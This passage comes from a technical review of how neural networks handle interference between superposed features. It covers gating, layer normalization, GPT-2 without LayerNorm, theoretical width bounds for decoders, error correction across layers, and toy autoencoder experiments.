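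Wang also injected interference directly. In each head, he took the shortest quarter of the value vectors and added to each a vector pointing along a value vector from another, usually unrelated, text. In the 124-million-parameter models, adding vectors 0.4 times the head's median vector length raised the loss by 0.110 without a gate, 0.042 with the norm gate and 0.029 with the projection gate. The loss rose least, by 0.021, in the model with only a sink, but that model gave the corrupted vectors just 20% of its attention, compared with 36% in the ungated model. The norm-gate model gave them 44%, yet its loss rose less than the ungated model's, so the gate must have removed some of the interference.

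At 0.8 times the median length, the order changed. With the norm gate, the loss rose by 4.40, more than the 2.63 without a gate, because the injected interference was now large enough to open the gate. With the projection gate, the loss rose by only 0.26, but that gate was vulnerable to interference along its own direction w. Both failures resemble a false positive in a ReLU neuron.

In one comparison, the shape of the interference mattered even more than its size. When Wang corrupted half of the value vectors in the ungated model, additions taken from real value vectors raised the loss by 0.48, while random noise of the same length raised it by 0.032. The difference was smaller in the pretrained Pythia models, a factor of 1.5 to 3 for all but the largest additions. Calculations that treat interference as random noise may therefore understate the damage it does.

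On ordinary text, the gates followed a fairly crude rule based mostly on token identity, which explained 77% to 81% of the variance in their values. They weakened punctuation and words such as "the" and "and" most. This pattern may help the model but have little to do with interference between superposed features.

### Layer normalization changes the scale

Layer normalization also rescales a whole vector, dividing it by σ, the standard deviation of its entries. Rescaling leaves the ratio of signal to interference unchanged, so by itself it removes no interference. The other steps, subtracting the mean and applying the learned parameters γ and β, are no better at separating signal from interference. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, note that neighbouring layers can absorb these, which leaves the division as the only nonlinear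 step.

Normalization nevertheless affects what a later threshold removes. Suppose h contains only k active features, each with value 1 along a random direction of length 1. The length of h is about √k, so σ is about √(k/d), which is also the standard deviation of the interference on a single projection. Dividing by σ therefore gives the interference a standard deviation of about 1 for any k and changes a signal of 1 to about √(d/k). The table shows example calculations for d = 10,000, with γ = 1, β = 0 and a reader that subtracts 5 before its ReLU.

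| Active features | Interference after normalization | Signal after normalization | Equivalent threshold on the raw projection | Effective activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 14.1 | 0.35 | 9.1 |
| 200 | 1 | 7.1 | 0.71 | 2.1 |

The threshold column follows from an identity:

ReLU(p/σ − t) = (1/σ) × ReLU(p − tσ)

A constant threshold t after normalization acts like a threshold of tσ before it, so the effective threshold rises with the interference. Janjušević and colleagues built this kind of adaptive threshold into their denoising network. With 100,000 features, the reader's threshold of 5 gives about 0.03 false positives per input in both rows. A fixed threshold of 0.5 on the raw projections gave about 20 false positives per input when 200 features were active.

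The drawback is that true signals weaken as more features become active. A feature with the value 1 has an effective activation of 9.1 when 50 features are active and 2.1 when 200 are. With 200 active, about four of them would fall below the threshold. A feature's effective activation now depends on how many others are active, even if their directions don't overlap with its own.

The threshold adapts only if the bias is added after the normalization. If the bias is built from a constant component of h, the normalization divides it by σ too, so the threshold stays fixed relative to the raw projection. A gated layer with no bias of its own could therefore lack an adaptive threshold. A large constant component would also dominate σ and make σ vary less.

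In practice, σ may vary by much less than the doubling in the table. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (2024) reports a spread in vector lengths of ±20%, with 90% coverage. Even modest changes can matter, because all the features in a vector share the same divisor. Perturbing the lengths by around 10% made the circuits studied in the paper collapse about 1% of the time.

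### The Softmax Linear Unit experiment

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic gives indirect evidence that layer normalization can reverse a filter. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted each MLP neuron to respond to one understandable feature. They replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons. The softmax turns these into positive weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest entries. Large entries suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature that relies on a single neuron survives, since (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, but one spread over many neurons shrinks, as when (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼).

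The neurons seemed easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding another layer normalization after the SoLU restored the lost performance. SoLU models with 10 million to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Elhage and colleagues added the normalization to improve training, but came to believe that it also let superposition back in. For example, SoLU turns (1, −1, 1, −1) into (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and layer normalization turns that back into exactly (1, −1, 1, −1). If the first neuron's input is 6 instead of 1, the result is about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), and the pattern on the other three neurons is gone. A feature spread across several neurons could therefore get through whenever no single neuron dominates.

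To check whether small activations carry other features, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand text examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". The weak activations included many more unrelated examples after the normalization than before. The sorting was informal, and he knew which examples were which. The result fits the idea, but the recovery in performance could still be partly due to better training. Elhage and colleagues call their evidence for superposition circumstantial.

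To judge interpretability, evaluators mainly looked at each neuron's strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. The researchers later became more pessimistic about this method, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it is strongly active and several when it is weakly active. A SoLU neuron could therefore seem to have one meaning while superposed features persisted in the small values that the normalization enlarges.

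*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) also found that the effect of SoLU depends on the network. SoLU changed the accuracy of ConvNeXt, which the paper describes as free of interference, by only about 1%, but it disrupted an architecture that the paper describes as dependent on interference.

### Removing layer normalization from GPT-2

Removing the division by σ tests whether a language model needs the adaptive threshold. Baroni and colleagues did this in all four sizes of GPT-2. They worked through the normalization layers one at a time, replacing σ with a constant, its average over many tokens, and training the model a little further before moving on to the next layer. As a control, they gave other copies the same amount of extra training with normalization intact. The losses below are for OpenWebText, the dataset used for the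 extra training.

| Model | Original | Control | Without normalization | Gap to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

The control is needed because the extra training alone improved the models on this dataset. Training for longer did not eliminate the difference. On a filtered version of The Pile, a different dataset, the models without normalization were between 0.03 and 0.10 worse than the best model of the same size.

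GPT-2 XL did much worse on the unfiltered Pile. Its average loss was 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. A very small number of sequences caused almost all of the increase in average loss, which Baroni and colleagues attribute to extreme overconfidence. The filter had removed sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, so the failures involved unfamiliar inputs. Without the division, an unusually long vector can produce unusually large projections in these layers.

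The models without normalization were also generally more confident. This may be partly because "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer depend on normalization. These neurons have large output weights but affect all possible next tokens about equally. With normalization, they can lower the model's confidence by increasing σ, which shrinks every other component of the vector. Disabling the three most important confidence neurons increased the loss of the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect on the version without normalization.

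The shared divisor also makes it harder to measure what a single component contributes. A standard estimate of an attention head's direct effect on the output holds σ fixed, but removing the head's output also changes the divisor for everything else. As a result, these estimates were off by an average of 49% of the true effect in the original GPT-2 Small, while the error was zero without normalization.

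GPT-2 can therefore work without recalculating σ for every token, but the experiment doesn't rule out that the original models use it. The constant kept projections on roughly the right scale for the biases that follow. The models also adapted by making the lengths of their vectors more uniform. If vector lengths barely vary, dividing by a constant does almost the same thing as dividing by σ, and a fixed bias needs little adjustment. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector for the first token in a text normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without normalization it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues encouraged uniform lengths with an additional training penalty, though they saw the same change without one. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a later presentation of the work by Baroni, Khara and colleagues, lists whether larger models would adapt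 as easily as an open question.

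## Theory: what nonlinear reading gains, and how errors build up over layers

A ReLU neuron estimates a feature from a single projection. A procedure that compares all the projections can recover values that the neuron gets wrong. Networks also compute new features from the ones they have read, so any interference that one layer doesn't remove becomes part of the next layer's input.

### Reading all the projections together

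A decoder is any procedure that estimates every feature's value from h. The three directions 120° apart show what a decoder gains by comparing projections. Each raw projection there is

pᵢ = 1.5fᵢ − 0.5(f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

The sum in brackets is the same for all three features, so it cancels when we subtract one projection from another. If no feature is negative and at least one is absent, we can subtract the smallest projection from all three, multiply by 2/3, and get the exact feature values.

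| True values | Raw projections | ReLU estimates | Joint estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.7, 0.1, −0.8 | 0.7, 0.1, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, −0.3, −0.3 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are present, the ReLU leaves the interference between them in place, while the joint decoder removes it. Adjusting the bias or scale of each ReLU would not help, because the same projection can come from different feature values. A projection of 0.5 onto feature 1 can come from feature 1 alone with value 0.5, or from feature 1 with value 1 when feature 2 is also present, and only the other projections can distinguish these cases.

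The joint decoder fails when all three features are present, as any decoder would. The three directions sum to zero, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves h unchanged. As Shi and colleagues point out, three equally active features produce the same h as an input with no active features, and the error grows without limit as their common value grows. Values of 1, 0.4 and 0.4 also give the same h as 0.6, 0 and 0.

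If two different inputs with at most k active features each produce the same h, their difference involves at most 2k features, and the directions of those features, weighted by the difference, sum to zero. This can't happen if every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, so a decoder can then separate all such inputs. Such independence requires at least 2k dimensions, or 100 for 50 active features, which is far fewer than any practical decoder needs. Since h already contains the information, most of the width in the results below compensates for the decoder's limitations.

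### The width each decoder needs

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to read every feature to within a tolerance ε, on every input with at most k active features and feature values between −1 and 1. The n feature directions and the n probes can be chosen freely. A width proportional to k² ln n is sufficient, and a width of about (k²/ln k) × ln(n/k) is necessary, with constants that depend on ε.

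The sufficient width comes from choosing directions that overlap by less than ε/k. The overlaps of k active features then add up to less than ε, even if they all have the same sign. Random directions achieve this at a width of about 4k² ln n/ε², by the earlier bound on large overlaps. For 100,000 features and a tolerance ε of ½, that is about 4,600 dimensions for 5 active features and 460,000 for 50. Giving each feature its own dimension would take only 100,000, so superposition saves no width in the second case.

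The necessary width is harder to prove, because probes that differ from the feature directions can avoid particular overlaps. The table of overlaps between probes and directions has rank at most the width d, and a low-rank table with ones on its diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. This holds for every large subset of the features, so the large entries can't be confined to a few pairs. Some probe must therefore have large overlaps with at least 2k other directions. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, and if those k features are active together, they push the reading off by more than the tolerance ε. The proof requires ε to be larger than √5·k^1.5/√n. With n = 100,000 features and ε = ½, it covers up to 17 active features.

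This much width is needed because the map must work even for the worst combination of features. Vompa shows that a width proportional to k is enough if linear reading only needs to succeed with high probability. By the normal approximation used earlier, the 4,600 dimensions that are enough for every combination of 5 features are also enough for most combinations of 50.

Sparse optimization needs a width nearly proportional to k and still works for every combination of active features. It comes from compressed sensing, which recovers sparse signals from few measurements. Among the lists of feature values that would produce h, the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. The joint decoder above does this for non-negative values in a plane. Garg and colleagues recount that a width proportional to k ln(n/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse input exactly, including the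 feature values. For 50 active features out of 100,000, k ln(n/k) is about 380 and k² ln n is about 29,000, ignoring constant factors.

The guarantee requires the decoder to know all the feature directions and h to contain nothing except the features. The standard proof also requires restricted isometry, meaning that the map from feature values to h nearly preserves the length of every sparse list of values. Suitable random directions have this property, but small overlaps alone do not ensure it. Shi and colleagues give the example of the three directions in a plane, which are as far apart as possible and still collide. Applying the guarantee to a trained network would require checking that its feature directions satisfy restricted isometry.

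A ReLU layer also can't carry out the optimization in one step. Iterative hard thresholding, which Vompa builds into a sparse autoencoder, uses repeated readings. Each step subtracts the current estimate's reconstruction from h, adds a reading of the remainder to the estimate, and keeps only the largest values.

Shi and colleagues give no general width for a single ReLU layer, because its performance depends on the activation function and the inputs. Their lower bound for linear maps applies only to decoders that do no further nonlinear computation. Garg and colleagues prove a version of the bound that allows each probe a bias and an activation function. In that version, each probe only has to determine whether its feature is present or absent. As with the false positives earlier, a bias can't help when the probe gives a higher reading for an input without the feature than for one with it.

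| Decoder | Inputs it must handle | Width, ignoring constants | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of k features | k² ln n is enough | Values within a tolerance |
| One linear map | Nearly every combination | k ln n is enough | Values within a tolerance |
| One linear map with a bias and a ReLU | Every combination | At least nearly k² | Presence or absence |
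| Sparse optimization | Every combination | k ln(n/k) is enough | Exact values |

A ReLU therefore gains little over a linear map if it has to be right on every input. It helps mainly on typical inputs. In the example with two rare features on one line, it raised R² from ½ to 0.99.

### Computing with shared neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study what happens when a network computes new features from old ones. Their features are Boolean, with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the task is to compute the AND of every pair. One neuron can compute a single AND:

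ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

The result is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, so Hänni and colleagues make the pairs share neurons:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features with weight 1, and give it a bias of −1. The neuron then responds when at least two features in its subset are present.
2. To read "A and B", average the outputs of all the neurons connected to both A and B.

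If each of 10,000 neurons connects to any given feature with probability 0.1, about 100 of them connect to both features A and B. Some of these neurons also connect to other active features, which causes errors.

| Features present | Correct value of "A and B" | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1.00 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1.10 |
| A, C | 0 | 0.10 |
| C, D | 0 | 0.01 |

When A and C are present, for example, a tenth of the 100 neurons also connect to C and output 1, while the rest output 0. Averaging all 100 outputs gives a false reading of 0.1. A wider layer can reduce this further by using sparser connections. With 40,000 neurons and a connection probability of 0.05, a pair still shares about 100 neurons, but the false reading falls to 0.05.

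The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the width. If each input feature has its own dimension, the width needed for a given error grows only like a power of ln n. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, each neuron receives raw projections that already contain interference, and the required width grows like √n, up to logarithmic factors.

Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also contains readable values for all of these ANDs. A linear probe can therefore find a value that the network never uses, so a successful probe does not show that the feature has an effective activation in any reader.

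### Why errors grow, and how rounding stops them

The output of this layer is only approximately right, and a second layer of the same kind increases the error. Suppose that readings are 1 + e for present features and e for absent ones. An AND neuron then outputs 1 + 2e when both inputs are present and 2e when only one is. The error doubles with each layer, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.8 after three more layers, and absent features look almost present. The error can grow even faster with shared neurons, because each one also adds up small errors from many absent features. Hänni and colleagues therefore warn that the error could grow exponentially with depth.

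It would stop growing if something restored the readings to 0 or 1 between layers. A single ReLU with a threshold can clear the errors on absent features but not those on present ones. The reader from earlier that subtracts 0.5 and doubles the result turns 0.1 into 0, but it also turns 1.1 into 1.2. Two ReLUs with different biases can do both jobs:

r(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

Below 0.25, both ReLUs are off and the result is 0. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the result rises with a slope of 2. Above 0.75, both ReLUs are on, their slopes cancel, and the result is 1.

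| Reading | After one rounding | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table describes error correction for a Boolean feature. An error of less than 0.25 disappears in one step, and somewhat larger errors disappear over several steps. An error of more than 0.5 leads to the wrong value, which ends up as free of noise as a correct one.

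For a graded feature, the same rounding to 0 or 1 destroys information. True values of 0.6, 1.1 and 2.0 all become 1, and a true value of 0.3 becomes 0. A later layer could undo some of the distortion from shrinkage, but nothing can undo the rounding, because different inputs now have the same output. Hänni and colleagues list their restriction to Boolean features as a limitation and consider it plausible that real networks also use features with many possible values.

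Two neurons per feature would also require 2n neurons, far more than a layer in superposition has. The features have to share the rounding neurons too, and the output has to fit back into d dimensions, which creates some new interference. Hänni and colleagues therefore prove a weaker result than perfect rounding. For up to about d^1.5 Boolean features, ignoring logarithmic factors, a single layer can reduce the interference by a large factor if the interference is already no bigger than about 1/√d. The layer fails with negligible probability.

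That is enough to make deep networks possible. Suppose each AND layer doubles the incoming error and adds 0.05. Without correction, the error after successive AND layers is 0.05, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.75. If a correction layer after each AND layer divides the error by ten, the error after an AND layer settles at about 0.06. Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with correction layers to emulate Boolean circuits whose depth is polynomial in m, the number of features at each stage. If at most s features are present at each stage, the networks have a width of about m^(2/3) × s², again ignoring logarithmic factors, and give the correct result on nearly all such inputs.

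### Exact recovery at every stage

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prevent errors from accumulating. Their network also computes pairwise ANDs with both inputs and outputs in superposition, but its results are exact. According to Borobia and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues pass approximate values along and correct them, while Adler and Shavit apply a threshold after each stage. Once the outputs are exactly 0 or 1, the network can encode them again without carrying errors forward, so it can chain any number of stages.

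In the most common case, where each input affects only a few outputs, the construction gives each output a "computational channel". This is a set of neurons, overlapping with the sets for other outputs, to which the network routes the relevant inputs before it combines them. (Networks trained by gradient descent can develop such channels too.)

Computing m′ ANDs this way takes a number of neurons proportional to √m′ × log m′, compared with about m′^(2/3) for the approximate method. This way therefore needs fewer neurons when m′ is large enough. For a million ANDs, however, √m′ × log₂ m′ is about 20,000 and m′^(2/3) is 10,000, so the approximate method could need fewer, depending on the factors these formulas leave out.

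Giving exact results for every permitted input also requires a larger network as more features are active. Adler and Shavit's basic construction assumes a fixed, small number of active inputs. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the required size by a factor of order v × 2^v × log m, where m is the number of input features. For v = 10, v × 2^v is 10,240, whereas the corresponding factor s² for the approximate method is 100.

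Adler and Shavit also prove a limit that holds for any activation function. A network that can compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs must have different parameters for different lists. Specifying a list takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits, so the parameters must hold at least that much information. A network with N neurons has about N² weights in each layer, so with a constant number of bits per weight and a constant number of layers it can compute at most on the order of N²/log N features. N neurons can store far more features than this, because the number they can store grows exponentially with N when the number of active features is fixed.

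### Noise that returns from inactive circuits

The same quadratic limit appears when a network runs many small circuits. Suppose we pack T circuits, each a small network with c neurons per layer, into a large network with d neurons per layer. Together the circuits need more than d neurons per layer, so they have to share. Only z circuits are active on a given input. We spread each circuit neuron over several network neurons and arrange the sharing so that any two circuits have at most one network neuron in common for each of their neurons.

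Interference then takes a detour through the inactive circuits:

1. In the first layer, an active circuit A writes to a neuron that it shares with an inactive circuit B. A reading of B should give 0, but it now contains a trace of A's signal.
2. The weights that implement B are still in the network. In the second layer they process the trace and send the result to the neurons that B uses there.
3. If only inactive circuits use such a neuron, its threshold removes the trace. If an active circuit uses it, the neuron has to let that circuit's signal through, and the trace passes with it.

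The trace in an inactive circuit has a typical size of √(zc/d) relative to the signal. Thresholds clear most of it at each layer, so it doesn't accumulate. The noise that returns to an active circuit has a typical size of √(zTc²/d²) per layer. Contributions from different layers are roughly independent, so the total noise grows with the square root of the number of layers. This noise depends on T, the number of circuits stored, because the weights of all the inactive circuits contribute to it. It first appears in the second layer of computation, so an experiment with only one layer would miss it.

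For this noise to stay small, zTc² must be much smaller than d². Tc² is the total number of weights per layer in the small circuits, and d² is the number per layer in the large network. The limit therefore has nearly the same form as Adler and Shavit's, although it comes from tracking errors instead of counting functions.

One network with hand-set weights had 1,000 neurons per layer and had to hold 557 circuits of four neurons each, which would need 2,228 neurons without sharing. Each circuit repeatedly rotated a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle. Since rotation is linear and would preserve any small error, each circuit also carried an on/off indicator, which two of its neurons rounded with the function r. The circuit suppressed small errors in its vector when the indicator was 0, but when the indicator was 1, it preserved both the vector's length and any noise in the vector. Gating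 a graded feature with a Boolean one therefore avoids the loss of magnitude that rounding causes, though only the gate benefits from error correction.

The average circuit did better than a guess of zero for the first three of five rotations, and for the first four if only one circuit was active. With one active circuit, every circuit did better than this guess for two rotations, but with three active, at least one did not on the first. Errors grew faster than calculated because the noise became large enough to switch on neurons that should have stayed off, and these let in more noise, which switched on more neurons. The failures seemed to start in the indicators of inactive circuits.

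The calculation was reliable only while T(c/d)² stayed below about 0.004. With 1,000 neurons and c = 4, that allows 250 circuits, which would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit held for 10,000 neurons, it would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. Narrow networks may therefore gain little from this kind of superposition. The test also used independent circuits, whereas a trained network can reuse neurons for computations that share a result.

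### Rectification and one-sided drift

Errors can also build up through the one-sided drift mentioned earlier, which arises because a ReLU removes only the negative half of the interference. *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* calculates the average of what remains when the interference is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the ReLU has no bias:

average output = σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

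In the earlier 10,000-dimensional example, where σ is 0.07, each absent feature has an average output of 0.028. Over all the absent features, these outputs add up to about 2,800, while the true signals add up to 50.

The paper argues that this drift accumulates when features are combined, but that depends on the bias and the next layer's weights. If those weights have mixed signs, much of the drift cancels. The next layer can also use its own bias to subtract a constant drift, but this works for only one level of activity, because the drift is proportional to σ and so doubles when four times as many features are active.

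A negative bias addresses the problem at its source. For a threshold of t standard deviations, the average output is

σ × (φ(t) − t·Q(t))

where φ(t) is the height of the standard normal curve at t and Q(t) is the probability of exceeding t. For the same example:

| Threshold ÷ σ | Threshold | Average output of an absent feature | Total over absent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.028 | 2,800 |
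| 1 | 0.07 | 0.0059 | 590 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.0006 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.00003 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.0000005 | 0.05 |

The average drift never reaches exactly zero, but it hardly matters once the threshold is beyond three or four standard deviations. At three standard deviations, the paper's formula for a large bias overstates the drift of a ReLU that subtracts the threshold by a factor of about eleven. The formula is closer to the average for hard thresholding, in which outputs above the threshold keep their full size.

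A fixed bias protects the network only while σ stays well below the threshold. With 200 active features instead of 50, the total at a threshold of 0.28 rises from 0.05 to about 120. The true signals total 200 before shrinkage. Layer normalization's adaptive threshold would avoid most of this increase.

Variation in σ also changes the average drift. Without a bias, moderate fluctuations in the variance of the interference, caused by related features with aligned directions, lower the average drift. This is because the drift is proportional to the square root of the variance, and the average of a square root is lower than the square root of the average. If the variance is 50% above its usual value half the time and 50% below it the other half, the average drift falls by 3%. When the threshold is larger than σ, fluctuations increase the average drift, as the paper claims they always do. With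 a threshold of three standard deviations, the same fluctuations nearly quadruple the drift, because the inputs with high variance contribute almost all of it. A negative bias therefore makes the drift much smaller but more dependent on unusual inputs.

*Structural Instability of Feature Composition* acknowledges that deeper models should break down sooner if the drift simply accumulated. It suggests that MLP layers prevent this by clearing interference at each step, but it doesn't test the idea. The two-ReLU function shows that such a reset is possible for Boolean features. A reset would also make a network insensitive to small disturbances of its activations, and researchers can look for this insensitivity in language models.

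## Experiments on small autoencoders with known features

The theory assumed particular feature directions and calculated the best thresholds for them, but a trained network has to learn both. When experimenters supply the features, they can check whether training reaches the same solution and what the network learns when features are related.

### The original toy model

The autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues built for *Toy Models of Superposition* compresses a list x of n feature values into d numbers, h = Wx, and reads them back with the same weights:

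x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W is the direction of feature i. Training can change its length as well as its angle, so wᵢ no longer needs to have length 1. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ. As a control, the researchers trained the same model without the ReLU.

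One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. The linear control gave the five most important features a dimension each and ignored the other 15, no matter how rare the features were. It set the bias for each ignored feature to that feature's average value, the best constant guess.

The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in opposite pairs, while the most important ones kept their own. When the features were very rare, all of them overlapped, some positively, and the biases became negative. Models with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly. Ordinary training therefore produces the negative bias that the theory requires.

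### Why negative interference is free

Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. With 20 features that are each active 10% of the time, 27% of inputs have exactly one active feature and 61% have two or more. If each is active 1% of the time, these shares fall to 17% and 1.7%. For rare features, the loss therefore depends mostly on inputs with a single active feature.

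Suppose that feature i is active with value 1 and the rest are absent. Without the ReLU or the biases, the error would be

Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ(wⱼ·wᵢ)²

With them, it is

Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·wᵢ + bⱼ)²

In both formulas, the first term is the loss from misreading the active feature and the second is the loss from interference. In the linear model, an overlap of −0.5 adds as much loss as one of +0.5, and Elhage and colleagues note that representing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile. In the ReLU model, an overlap of −0.5 adds no interference loss if the bias is at most 0.5. With a bias of −0.1, positive overlaps up to 0.1 also add no interference loss.

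The pentagon from the background section shows how training balances these terms. Five equally important features in a plane, each active 5% of the time, form a regular pentagon. Neighbours overlap positively, and the trained model offsets this with slightly negative biases and longer feature vectors. If active features always had the value 1, a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45 would reconstruct a single active feature perfectly. Its output would be 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and each neighbour's would be 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0. But a value of 0.5 would come out as 0.28, and values below 0.31 would come out as 0. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error for one active feature is smallest with a bias of about −0.29. A feature at full strength then still causes a false output of about 0.14 in each neighbour.

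How rare does a feature have to be before sharing pays? Elhage and colleagues examined two features in a single dimension, where the model can either drop one or store them in opposite directions. Let each feature be active with probability p, and let the second have importance I relative to the first, with I no greater than 1. Dropping the second feature costs I(p/3 − p²/4). Opposite directions without a bias cost p²(1 + I)/6, all of it from inputs where both are active. Sharing is therefore better when

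p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

For two equally important features, that means being active less than 57% of the time. If the second is a tenth as important, the limit is 16%. Trained models also switched abruptly between these solutions instead of gradually turning one into the other.

Negative interference becomes harmful when several features are active, because it then reduces true signals. Trained models limited this harm by dividing the features into small groups. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the model often used opposite pairs, which need half a dimension per feature. It also used triangles (⅔ of a dimension each), tetrahedra (¾) and pentagons (⅖). The groups were at right angles to one another, so each feature received interference only from others in its group. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such neat shapes were at least partly peculiar to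 the toy model. The model's features were also independent of each other, unlike words in a text.

### When interference carries information

If two words always occur together, a model with one dimension can represent both with the same vector of length 1/√2, so that each reading is ½f₁ + ½f₂. When both words are present, f₁ and f₂ are 1, so both readings are also 1. Half of each reading comes from interference, but the model doesn't need to filter it out because the readings are correct.

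If one of the words occurs alone, both readings are ½, which is wrong for both words. A model could lengthen the vectors to 1 and add a bias of −1. The readings would still be 1 when both words are present, but 0 when only one is. This would remove the false positive for the absent word, but the model would also miss the word that is present.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tests how far this applies to real text. Its features are the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding common ones such as "the". Each feature is 1 if the word occurs anywhere in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and 0 otherwise. About 1.6 million such blocks served as training data for autoencoders like those of Elhage and colleagues. The true feature values are known, but the correlations between them come from real text.

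In the two-word example, the linear reading works because the two values only vary together. More generally, if the feature values vary in no more than d independent ways, a linear autoencoder with d dimensions can reproduce them exactly. Measured from the features' averages, the interference on feature i is then

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) × fᵢ

so it is proportional to the signal it adds to. Real text satisfies the condition only approximately. The remaining variation causes errors on absent words, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of them.

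Whether training produces this solution depends partly on the number of dimensions. A smaller experiment used 12 artificial features correlated like the months of the year, so that neighbours in the cycle tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, both the ReLU autoencoder and a linear one arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, the linear one still did, but the ReLU one arranged them in opposite pairs. Six dimensions are the fewest that can hold 12 features in opposite pairs with no positive overlaps.

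Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, also matters. Filtering interference requires a vector of length about 1 for every represented feature, so the squared weights add up to about n. In the linear solution, they add up to only d. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, these totals are 10,000 and 200. Related words formed clear clusters in a model with 200 dimensions and weaker ones with 800, but adding weight decay made the clusters at 800 clear again.

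Both mechanisms affect words connected with the Beatles. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members were too rare to get nearly independent directions. The model barely reconstructed any of these words when it was the only active feature, but on real text the R² for each was above 0.5. As in the earlier "Christmas" example, the other words usually brought the reading closer to 1, and the negative bias suppressed false positives when similar words appeared without "Beatles". Because the reading depends so heavily on context, it is closer to an estimate of whether the text is about the Beatles than to a detector of the word itself.

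Overlaps can also cancel. The 12 months' contributions to the reading for "Christmas" add up to nearly zero, so a text that only lists the months does not produce a false positive.

To measure how many words still depended on the ReLU, the researchers trained a linear decoder on the compressed activations of a model with 800 dimensions. At a threshold of R² = 0.5, the linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. More than half the vocabulary fell in neither group, presumably because neither decoder recovered those words well enough. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were at right angles.

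Given these results, interference cannot be assumed to be random noise unrelated to the signal. Among correlated features, smaller overlaps are not always better, and a feature's reading may be least accurate when the feature is active alone. A threshold is still needed, since most of the words that the 800-dimensional model recovered required a nonlinear decoder. The experiment does not show what the balance between the two mechanisms would be in a language model, which has to predict text instead of reproducing a list of words. The paper gives no general rule for when each mechanism dominates.

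### Silencing one feature

A negative bias that hides interference can also hide a real signal. *Hidden not Deleted* examines this in autoencoders with 16 features and four dimensions. Each feature is present with probability 0.1 and, when present, has a value between 0.2 and 1. The weights that write a feature into h are separate from those that read it, unlike in the original toy model. The main experiment fixed the writing weights so that two features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions.

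Such models can learn opposite pairs without having them imposed. In separate runs that also trained the writing weights, 13 of 240 models put A and B in nearly opposite directions. When A and B never occurred together in the data, 116 of 240 models did.

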